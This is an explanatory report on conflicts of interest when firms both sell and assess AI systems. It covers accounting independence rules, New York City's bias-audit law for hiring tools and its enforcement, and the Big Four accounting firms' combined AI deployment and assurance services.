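# Conflicts of interest when the vendor selling AI also certifies it

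## How a seller's interest can affect a certificate

A conflict of interest in AI assurance arises when the firm that vouches for an AI system also stands to gain from a good result. Suppose a consultancy installs a model that a bank uses to score loan applicants and reject those below a cut-off. A year later, the bank wants evidence that the model treats men and women alike. It hires the same consultancy, whose staff run some tests and sign a report that the model is fair. The report may well be correct. But a bad result would have embarrassed the consultancy and endangered its maintenance contract with the bank, and readers cannot tell how much this affected the report.

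Assurance here means a stated opinion, based on evidence and set criteria, that lets other people rely on a claim about a system. An assessor is any person or firm that audits, evaluates, verifies or certifies an AI system. The consultancy is also an intermediary, a firm between the AI's developer and its users, as are resellers and hiring-software vendors. Bundling is when one firm, or several under common ownership, sells both an AI deployment and the assessment of that deployment. A good argument for bundling is that the installer already knows the system and has the data, so it can probably do the assessment faster and more cheaply than a newcomer.

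### The vocabulary of assessment

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that train the most capable models, uses "assessment" as the broad term. An evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, while verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. The consultancy would be evaluating the model if it compared loan approval rates for men and women, and verifying a claim if it checked the bank's statement that the model never receives an applicant's sex. An audit is more demanding, because a qualified party must systematically examine an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

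The remaining terms come from product testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standards bodies' vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. Where a law sets the requirements, the demonstration usually has to come before sale. Certification is a third party's statement that a product, process or system meets the requirements. Accreditation is a statement that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. For example, a laboratory certifies a toy, and an accreditation body accredits the laboratory. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the British government considered certifying individual AI assurance professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms, and decided to start with the professionals.

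ISO/IEC also sort assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment comes from the provider of what is being assessed, a group that includes its designers, owners and investors. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. A first party's statement that its product passes has a separate name, a declaration.

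The consultancy's fairness report is a declaration under these definitions, because the consultancy supplied the model. The bank did not build the model, so it may sincerely regard the report as an outside opinion.

Even an outside auditor can lack the independence that "third party" suggests. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit regimes in areas including nursing homes, company accounts and children's products. In many of them, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. They concluded that if the company also sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and little happens afterward, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit".

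### Independence and the five threats to it

The accounting profession has detailed rules on this problem. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, lets the assessor reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the assessor's integrity or objectivity had been compromised. This third party knows the relevant facts but need not be an accountant.

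ISO/IEC use "independence" more narrowly than accountants do, to mean freedom from another's control or authority. They use "impartiality" for freedom from bias and conflicts of interest. A testing company that depends on one developer's fees could therefore be independent in the ISO/IEC sense and still fail the accountants' test.

Appearances matter even when an assessor is honest, because readers cannot observe honesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 screening models are unfair, that competent tests would catch all of them, and that assessors soften half of the bad reports enough for the models to pass. Then 90 models receive certificates, and 10 of those are unfair. A reader who cannot tell which assessors softened reports has to treat every certificate as having a one-in-nine chance of being wrong, including those from assessors who softened none.

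IESBA lists five threats to independence. The definitions below follow its code, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the assessor's judgement. A testing firm owns shares in the developer whose model it tests, or hopes to win the next installation contract.
- Self-review: the assessor fails to evaluate properly some earlier work by itself or its own firm. The bank's consultancy is in this position. IESBA's own example is very close to it: an accountant implements a client's financial systems, then issues an assurance report on how effectively they operate.
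- Advocacy: the assessor promotes a client's position so far that its objectivity suffers. A firm lobbies against a testing law on a developer's behalf and then assesses that developer's model.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic. An engineer leaves a developer's safety team and six months later leads the outside evaluation of her former colleagues' work.
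- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively. A developer lets it be known that a critical report would end the assessor's early access to unreleased models.

For assurance work other than auditing or reviewing financial statements, IESBA's code sometimes allows a firm to design or install an IT system and then report on it. The firm must identify the threat this creates and reduce it to an acceptable level, for instance by using separate staff or a reviewer who took no part in the installation. If no safeguard is good enough, the firm must change or drop the service, or end the assurance engagement. The American rule for company auditors is stricter. Since the Enron scandal, it has barred them from selling financial information systems work to the companies they audit. IESBA's code binds only accountants, so a software company that sells bias audits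 does not have to follow it.

### Three arrangements behind one word

People use "conflict of interest" for at least three different arrangements in AI.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer assesses its own system. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, collected public comments on this practice. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) records that many commenters wanted developers and deployers to assess their own systems, because insiders have the relevant material and internal methods were more mature than external ones. Some industry groups added that companies would look less hard for problems if the law forced them to publish internal assessments. NTIA accepted that self-assessment has value and will often be the starting point for outside work, but judged it unlikely to be sufficient, because entities that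 evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. The engineers' association IEEE told the agency that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest".

Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure inside a company that trains frontier models. The managers who compete on capability, speed and market position also decide when a system is too risky to release, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Readers of a developer's own safety report at least know that it concerns the developer's product.

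Bundling is harder to spot when an intermediary both sells and certifies the model, because the report and the model carry different names. The intermediary may have chosen the model, adapted it, connected it to the client's data and set the cut-off, so an adverse finding can implicate its own work even when the developer did nothing wrong. It may also earn a commission on the software. IESBA lists such commissions among its examples of conflicts of interest for accountants who advise clients on what to buy.

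The last arrangement involves a separate assessor that sells no installations but depends on the developer for fees, access or future work. It resembles credit rating, where the issuer of a bond pays the agency that rates it. Commenters quoted in NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) feared that auditors would be captured by the companies that hire them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that a provider has little reason to hire a rigorous auditor when a superficial one is available. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers of frontier models take part in outside evaluations mostly by choice. Even an unpaid assessor may therefore feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would damage the relationship if it wants access to the next model.

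NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) proposes building up the auditing profession and then requiring its use. It recommends that auditors disclose their methods and their criteria for independence, that government help create auditor certifications, and that agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk systems, after a delay if there are too few competent auditors. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, quoted in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), wanted American businesses to hire developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers", and preferred voluntary frameworks because they are more adaptable. This is a fair objection to the cost of compulsory audits, but it leaves open whether anyone should trust the audits that companies already buy voluntarily, which are a waste of money if they don't inform their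 readers.

### A small incentive calculation

A rough formula helps to compare the arrangements. Suppose an assessor has found a serious fault and can either report it plainly or soften the report. Let *q* be the chance of losing the client after a bad report, *N* the value of the business at stake, *p* the chance that a softened report comes to light, and *L* what exposure would cost the assessor in damages and lost reputation. Softening pays when

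*q* × *N* > *p* × *L*.

The figures below are hypothetical. In both rows *q* is 0.4, *p* is 0.05 and *L* is $10 million. The installer has $5 million of business with the client, and the audit-only firm has $0.5 million.

| Assessor | Expected loss from candour (*q* × *N*) | Expected loss from softening (*p* × *L*) | Softening pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installer that also audits | $2 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
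| Audit-only firm | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | No |

The two firms face the same law and the same risk of exposure. Only *N* differs.

A ban on selling other services to the same client lowers *N*, as does a limit on how much revenue may come from one client. In this example, the installer is no longer tempted once *N* falls below $1.25 million. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often set the revenue limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, which may be hard to meet where there are only a few frontier developers to serve.

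If a regulator or insurer appoints and pays the assessor, the client can no longer dismiss it for reporting bad news, and *q* falls. A rule that the fee must not depend on the result helps less than it seems to, because the assessor may still hope for next year's contract. Published methods, repeat tests by others and inspection of the assessors raise *p*, while legal liability and the threat of losing accreditation raise *L*. For these last measures alone to deter the installer, they would have to raise *p* from 5 to 20 per cent, or *L* from $10 million to $40 million.

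The audit-only firm would also profit from softening if *p* dropped below 2 per cent. That could easily happen in AI, where Brundage and colleagues report that assessors usually work under confidential contracts and public reports often omit the details needed to check the result. An audit-only firm with one very large client may also have as much to lose as the installer.

Some evidence suggests that assessors respond to these terms. In the research that Raji and colleagues review, car owners were less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their vehicle, which corresponds to *q*. Stations with more opportunity to sell those owners other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits, as one would expect from a larger *N*. Pay consultants who sold additional services recommended higher salaries for chief executives. However, one study found that the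 prospect of other sales could lower the quality of statutory audits but had no effect on independent expert reports for takeover targets.

The formula leaves out professional ethics. Many assessors report faults even when it costs them money, so the inequality shows when a firm has a financial incentive to overlook faults but does not predict what a given firm will do.

It also leaves out honest blind spots, which may matter more for an installer. IESBA warns of unconscious bias, including the tendency to favour information that confirms an existing belief. Suppose the consultancy's engineers considered sex and age when they built the bank's model, but not postcodes that correlate with race. They will probably test for sex and age, find nothing, and sign in good faith. Heavier penalties would not change their report, because they believe it. Someone else has to check the model, and that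 person will start out knowing less about it. Raji and colleagues give the example of housing advertisements on a large platform, where an auditor might need significant time just to understand the data.

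## Hiring software and New York City's bias audit law

Hiring software scores, ranks or sorts job applicants using data such as CVs, recorded interviews or scores from short computer games. Two companies that sell it, HireVue and pymetrics, hired outsiders to look for bias in their products before any law required this. New York City later required bias audits for some hiring tools and defined who could perform them.

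### Two audits that vendors ordered

HireVue, whose customers include Walmart and Goldman Sachs, hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, to audit its hiring software. According to HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, ORCAA's staff reviewed documents, took the assessments as candidates would and interviewed people with a stake in the system. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* adds that ORCAA did not examine the training data or the code. The audit covered only a hiring test for early-career candidates. HireVue was still studying how accents related to scores from video interviews. A different firm, Landers Workforce Science, examined validity, or whether the assessments select people who will be good at the job.

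The only public account of who set the audit's scope comes from HireVue, ORCAA's client. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said the company was open to a wider audit, that ORCAA asked to concentrate on one use, and that they chose a representative one together. She also said HireVue did not limit ORCAA's access. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment.

HireVue put the full report on its website. In January 2021 it issued a press release quoting ORCAA's finding that the predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Critics called this a publicity stunt based on a narrow audit. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* (2023) reports accusations of "audit-washing". HireVue replied that anyone could read the report and that the press release had specified its limits. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder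 of Arthur, a company that sells bias monitoring, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" and blamed HireVue for turning it into marketing material.

In 2020, pymetrics hired a team led by Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, to audit its hiring tool. Over three months the team analysed the data that went into the models, reviewed the company's quality checks and ran test attacks on the system. It also checked the tool's decisions against the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb among US employment regulators under which a group's selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate is a warning sign of discrimination. Wilson told HR Brew that "overall, they passed the audit". He did not assess the tool's validity, because its games drew on cognitive science and he did not feel fully qualified to judge them. The results were peer reviewed, and pymetrics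 posted them on its website.

Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity runs a certification course for AI auditors, dismissed both companies' reports as "a consulting gig". He wanted independent standards, certified practitioners and no feedback loop to the client. Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, classify the pymetrics work as a collaborative audit by an outside team without safeguards against conflicts of interest. They work for BABL AI, which also sells audits. Wilson attributed the differences between audits to the lack of a "sustained ecosystem" to support and direct them.

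Both vendors chose and paid their auditors, and HireVue also controlled the publicity, but nothing in these accounts suggests that either auditor softened a finding. However, the companies that bought audits voluntarily were probably not typical. O'Neil said she most often lost work because lawyers feared that she would find a problem their company could not fix, and that the company would then lose "plausible deniability". The Markup reported that audits that did take place almost always came with nondisclosure agreements, so HireVue and pymetrics were unusually open.

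### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was meant to remove this choice. It covers "automated employment decision tools", software that uses statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. Employers and employment agencies may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) supplied the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

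Under DCWP's rule, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer that gives a software score 45 per cent of the weight and an interview 55 per cent needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule the interview, but it would need one for the same software if it swapped the weights.

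Employers must publish a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no pass mark for the audit. DCWP explains in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

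The central statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In DCWP's example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 per cent). White applicants have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84, just above the four-fifths line. Auditors must repeat the calculation for sex and for combinations of sex, race and ethnicity. Some of these groups are tiny, such as the example's 17 Native American women. The tool selects seven of them, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if they justify this and still report the group's size and rate.

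When a tool scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the whole sample's median. This can hide a difference near the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate, but the published ratio is still 0.92.

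Missing data can matter even more. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far a ratio could move if every applicant of unknown race or sex belonged to the same group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

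DCWP's example includes 250 unknown applicants. If all of them were Black, the rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27 per cent (170 ÷ 640) to 66 per cent (420 ÷ 640). With the white rate unchanged, the impact ratio would lie between 0.51 and 1.27, compared with 0.84 in the published table. The extremes are unlikely, since unknown applicants rarely all belong to one group, but a reader of the summary cannot tell where in that range the true ratio lies.

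### The test for an independent auditor

DCWP's first draft of the rules, *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), required only that the auditor be "not involved in using or developing" the tool. In the draft's example, an employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor conducts it with its own data. After public comments, DCWP tightened the definition, and in the final version of the example, the vendor gives its data to an independent auditor.

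The final rule requires an auditor capable of "objective and impartial judgment", and then excludes three kinds of people and firms:

- anyone who "is or was involved in using, developing, or distributing" the tool;
- anyone who has "an employment relationship" during the audit with the vendor or with an employer that wants to use the tool;
- anyone who has "a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in either of them during the audit.

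The words "is or was" matter for bundling because they set no time limit. A consultancy that resold a tool five years ago still cannot audit it. This wording firmly addresses the self-review threat, at least for people who worked on the tool itself. The rule covers other commercial ties in much less detail. The table below applies the rule's wording to some common arrangements, using "apparently" to mark inferences where the text does not address the point directly.

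| Arrangement | Under the rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own staff audit the tool | Forbidden | They work for the vendor |
| A consultancy sells an employer the tool, then audits it | Forbidden | It distributed the tool |
| The auditor owns shares in the vendor | Forbidden | It has a direct financial interest |
| The vendor buys one audit for many employers | Permitted with conditions | Each employer must have given the auditor its own data, or never have used the tool |
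| The auditor also sells the vendor monitoring software | Apparently permitted | A supplier is not an employee or an investor |
| The auditor rebuilds a biased model, then audits it again | Apparently forbidden | Rebuilding the model is developing it |
| The auditor advises on repairs but leaves the work to the vendor | Unclear | Advice may or may not count as involvement in development |
| The vendor pays the same auditor every year | Apparently permitted | The rule limits neither fees nor length of service |

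None of the exclusions mentions common ownership, which leaves another gap. A vendor's sister company might own no shares in the vendor and have had no part in the tool. To disqualify it as an auditor, a regulator would have to argue that the company had a material indirect interest or could not judge impartially.

In DCWP's guidance, the answer to whether a vendor can do a bias audit of its own tool begins "Yes", but the explanation only allows the vendor to have an independent auditor do it. The vendor may commission the audit and coordinate the data, although the employer remains legally responsible. Frida Polli, who ran pymetrics and later became chief data scientist at the hiring-technology company Harver, told Bloomberg Government that an audit at the vendor's level makes sense because a change to her algorithm affects all her clients. One shared audit also costs less than dozens of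 separate ones. The drawback is that the vendor, a large customer for the auditor, chooses that auditor on behalf of many employers. A summary for Harver's Soft Skills Platform, posted on an employer's website, shows how a vendor's audit is passed on to an employer that uses the tool.

Nobody licenses the auditors, and the law does not require DCWP to approve them. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter on the second draft asked for clear professional standards for auditors, but the final rule contains only the independence test.

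### How one group of auditors filled the gaps

Lam and colleagues tried to supply some of the missing standards. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets published criteria drawn from a law or standard. The auditor learns how the system works, collects documents from the client, and checks that the evidence is true, for instance by watching the client repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes an opinion on each criterion and certifies the outcome.

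The criteria for the New York audits fall into three groups. The first covers the impact ratios, including the choice of data and the definition of a successful outcome. The second covers whether somebody with defined duties is accountable for bias, and the third covers whether the company has assessed the risks. These criteria are more demanding than Local Law 144, which requires only the ratios.

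They are also built for indirect verification, in which the client tests its own system and the auditor checks the results. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* is an example. The auditors give an opinion on whether the client's statements are free from material error, but take no position on whether the law covers the tool. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, while verification is more efficient for clients with their own audit teams. In verification, the client first chooses the data and metrics, and the auditor then has to notice any problems with them.

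Their definition of independence allows the client to pay the auditor, which is the usual arrangement. An auditor qualifies if it has no contract with the client, or if the client pays the audit fee but the auditor has rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They acknowledge that clients can shop around for a lenient auditor, so a firm that adopts stricter independence rules takes a business risk and has a reason to meet only the legal minimum.

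The authors disclose that they write partly as consultants and partly as auditors. *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* (Brown, 2023), which presents a case study, appears on BABL AI's website. The site also advertises consulting and an auditor certification, though this does not mean that the firm advises and audits the same client. Shea Brown, its chief executive, takes a stricter line than the city in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (2026), warning that an audit by a firm with a consulting relationship to the vendor will face credibility problems with regulators.

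### What employers and auditors did

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and applicant notices from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Others may have decided that their tool fell outside the definition, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have put the report somewhere hard to find. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

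A less benign explanation is that employers withheld bad audits. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, and 96 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Consumer Reports' summary of the research, *New Research*, cites forthcoming work suggesting that many hiring tools miss that threshold, which would make the published audits unrepresentatively favourable. Employers had a financial reason to withhold results, because the theoretical maximum fine was $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more.

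Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, then collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours, because the city kept no central register, and yielded 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio fell below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier 96 per cent, since a single audit contains many ratios. It also suggests that auditors, whatever their incentives, included unwelcome numbers in reports that employers then published.

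The audits varied widely in quality. Some auditors who lacked real data generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results did not show how the tool treats real applicants. Another test dataset produced identical selection rates for every group. One auditor gave tools a "passed" verdict even where race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Across the collection, 83 per cent of audits reported missing race or sex data. Where an audit gave the number of applicants with missing data, the researchers recalculated its ratios and found that 70 per cent could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. If those applicants resembled the ones whose race and sex were known, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

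The audit reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools appeared to contain results from the same underlying analyses. The rule allows employers to pool their data, so this may have been legal, but a JetBlue applicant could not tell how much of the audit concerned JetBlue's own applicants.

The market was small, with eleven auditors producing all the reports and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, accounting for 56 per cent. The researchers could find 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, nearly all by the same auditor as before. Repeat business creates a familiarity threat, but it may also just reflect the effort of teaching a new auditor how the system works. The data are not enough to separate the two.

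An auditor with no financial tie to a vendor can still depend on the vendor for evidence. Groves and colleagues, whose study Gerchick and colleagues summarise, analysed public comments on the draft rules and interviewed firms that provided audits. The auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed, and worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors cherry-pick favourable data. Wright and colleagues add that employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's system and training data.

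### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff called its 311 hotline with test complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

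DCWP had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write that these involved auditor independence, audit quality, data and publication, but do not say how many concerned independence. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part.

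Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells audits under the law and would gain from tougher enforcement. Even so, they report that DCWP declined to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's statement to prospective clients in 2026 that the city had signalled a more proactive approach. Brown also mentions that vendors without data on applicants' race or sex could infer it, although he advises them to consult a privacy professional first. DCWP's 2023 guidance bars inferred data from these audits.

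### Where the law was weakest

The law's scope and enforcement look weaker than its independence requirement. That requirement can protect an applicant only if the employer accepts that the law applies and publishes an audit. In the study of 391 employers, the students could find no audit for 373, so they could not assess whether those employers had used an independent auditor. DCWP then chose the 32 companies it checked from researchers' lists of firms that had already published audits, which made employers that had posted nothing less likely to be checked than those that had tried to comply.

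The law also gave auditors relatively little reason to soften their findings, because a poor ratio triggered no duty to change the tool. Employers who feared lawsuits could leave the report unpublished. The independence rule in Local Law 144 has therefore hardly been tested. If the city introduced a pass mark and forced employers to publish, a bad result would reduce the vendor's sales, and the vendor would be more likely to dismiss the auditor who reported it. The yearly fees and side contracts that the rule apparently permits would then pose a greater risk.

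DCWP deliberately set no requirements for test data, to leave room for best practice to develop, so even an auditor with no commercial motive could produce a meaningless result. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said vendors similarly look to regulators' guidelines to decide what to test "and test only those things". There is still a case for putting more of the blame on auditors' lack of independence. The audits with random scores and the unbroken run of passes came from auditors who were formally independent, and the Comptroller's staff raised independence as a problem in its own right.

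### The law in late 2026 and newer state rules

The annual audit requirement was still in force in 2026. That year the City Council passed *Local Law 25*, which orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the 2021 law appeared too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

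Brown wrote in April 2026 that two newer state rules, Colorado's AI law and California's regulations on automated decisions, do not require an independent audit, though California's strongly encourage one. The EU also lets providers of hiring systems carry out the required assessment internally. A firm that installs a hiring tool in Colorado or California could therefore test it as well, unless another rule forbids it or the customer objects. Brown, whose firm sells audits, reports that large customers in those states increasingly demand audit documents before they buy, and he expects them to ask about the auditor's independence.

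## Consultancies that install AI and also assure it

New York City's Local Law 144 bars a firm that installs a hiring tool from performing the tool's bias audit. The rules for most other AI systems are looser. The four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four) all help clients adopt AI, and since 2025 each has launched or expanded services that assess it. The firms' announcements of these services are advertisements, so they are better evidence of what the firms offer than of how well the services work.

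### What the firms install

PwC gives the most detail. In May, PwC (2026) announced that it would train and certify 30,000 of its American staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and open a joint centre with Anthropic. It listed systems already running at clients, including an HR application that handles thousands of transactions a day and an underwriting system that cut an insurer's process from ten weeks to ten days. PwC was also helping Anthropic's finance office with controls and payroll, so Anthropic is both its partner and its client. PwC (2026) had introduced its own client platform, PwC One, in March. In September, PwC (2026) expanded an alliance with the data company Palantir.

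PwC says on its sales page *Move from AI experimentation to high-value deployment* that it designs and deploys systems built on Claude, and that every deployment is "governed, accountable and built to scale". Because PwC is making this promise about its own work, it would be a first-party claim in ISO/IEC's vocabulary.

Deloitte has a similar arrangement. Anthropic's *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network* describes a programme to certify 15,000 Deloitte professionals to help install Claude. In April, Deloitte also set up a separate practice to install AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) using Google's Gemini Enterprise (Deloitte, 2026).

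In May 2026, KPMG agreed with Anthropic to build Claude into Digital Gateway, the platform it shares with tax clients (KPMG, 2026). KPMG's American firm also became a preferred consultant for installing Anthropic's products at companies owned by private equity funds. A year earlier, KPMG had launched Workbench, a platform on which clients choose among AI agents (KPMG, 2025). KPMG labels the tools there "Trusted AI", which is again a first-party declaration.

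The evidence for EY is thinner. When EY (2026) announced new AI tools for its auditors in April, Marie-Laure Delarue said that EY's work to change itself had put it in a unique position to help others adopt AI on a large scale. She credited an alliance with Microsoft. Her claim is general, unlike PwC's list of running systems, but she is EY's global head of assurance.

### What the firms sell as assurance

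*Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025), published in the Financial Times in June, reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services. The firms hoped to repeat the profits they had made from checking companies' environmental and social reports. Hundreds of British firms already sold some form of AI assurance, but AI developers themselves supplied most of it. Some of it was only light advice or a check against a single law.

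PwC (2025) launched "Assurance for AI" in the United States that month. PwC UK (2025) gave a more exact description in July. Its formal opinions cover a client's controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that a person must approve large payments. PwC UK also tests AI systems for accuracy and fairness, but it classes this as advice. A client could therefore buy a formal opinion that its controls are sound without getting any opinion on how often the model is wrong.

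The other firms' lists are longer and less exact. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) reports that KPMG's services range from risk assessments and model validation to formal opinions, including SOC reports, an American format for accountants' reports on a company's controls. KPMG's brochure *AI Trust* (2025) lists "AI development and deployment" and "AI assurance" in one collection of services. Deloitte (2026) expanded its services in August, "combining advisory and assurance services" from early exploration to full deployment. EY (2026) presented its new AI assurance services as support for clients' "AI-enabled transformations". EY's *Building trust through assurance in an AI-driven world* also lists algorithmic audits, checks on AI suppliers and continuous monitoring.

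| Firm | AI it sells or installs | Assurance it sells | Stated independence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Claude, Gemini Enterprise | Risk assessments, model validation, SOC reports | Some services may be closed to "attest clients" |
| EY | General help with adopting AI, with Microsoft as its ally | Algorithmic audits, supplier checks, monitoring | Names independence as a strength of outside assessors, with no rule for AI that EY installed |
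| KPMG | Claude, Digital Gateway, Workbench | Model validation, control testing, formal opinions | Some services may be closed to audit clients and their affiliates |
| PwC | Claude, PwC One, Palantir | Formal opinions on AI controls | PwC UK calls assurance "distinct from" its advisory services |

The disclaimers differ in which clients they cover. Deloitte's, in a brochure about modernising clients' technology with Claude (Deloitte, 2026), refers to "attest clients". In American accounting, that term includes companies that buy formal opinions on things other than their accounts, so the disclaimer could apply to a company that buys an opinion on its AI. KPMG's mentions only audit clients and their affiliates. In these announcements, none of the four firms commits to refusing an opinion on AI that it installed for a company it does not audit, though they may have unpublished internal rules.

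It is also hard to tell what a buyer is getting. *AI assessments* (2025), a paper by EY and the accountants' professional body ACCA, criticises policy documents for using "assurance", "audit", "certification" and several other terms interchangeably. It sorts the work into three types. Governance assessments examine a company's policies and staff, conformity assessments compare a system with laws or standards, and performance assessments measure results such as accuracy.

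The firms add to the confusion by using these terms loosely. When PwC Canada (2026) began certifying companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, it called the service both "certification" and "accreditation" in its announcement, although ISO/IEC reserve "accreditation" for judgements about assessors. KPMG and Anthropic plan to "embed" AI assurance in the design of their joint systems, where "assurance" can hardly mean an outsider's opinion.

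Much of this work ends without a formal opinion. *Deloitte: Enhanced due diligence processes for third-party models* is a case study on the British government's website about a client that wanted to check a supplier's algorithm. Deloitte reviewed the algorithm's robustness and transparency for the client's risk committee, but the client "did not require a formal assurance opinion". A private review like this is less of a worry than a signed opinion because only the client reads it, and the client knows what else the firm has sold it.

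### Where self-review begins in one engagement

Suppose an insurer asks a Big Four firm how it could use AI to settle household claims. A different firm audits the insurer's accounts. The consultants recommend an agent built on the model of a developer allied with their firm, and propose that a person approve every payment above $5,000. If the firm later gives an opinion on whether the arrangement is sound, it faces a self-review threat, because it would be judging its own work, starting with this advice. The alliance adds a self-interest threat, because a negative report would reflect badly on a product the firm promotes.

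The problem gets worse when the firm installs the agent. The firm's engineers connect it to the claims records, write its instructions and build the approval step. The insurer's managers sign off on each choice, but they mostly choose among options the firm has drafted.

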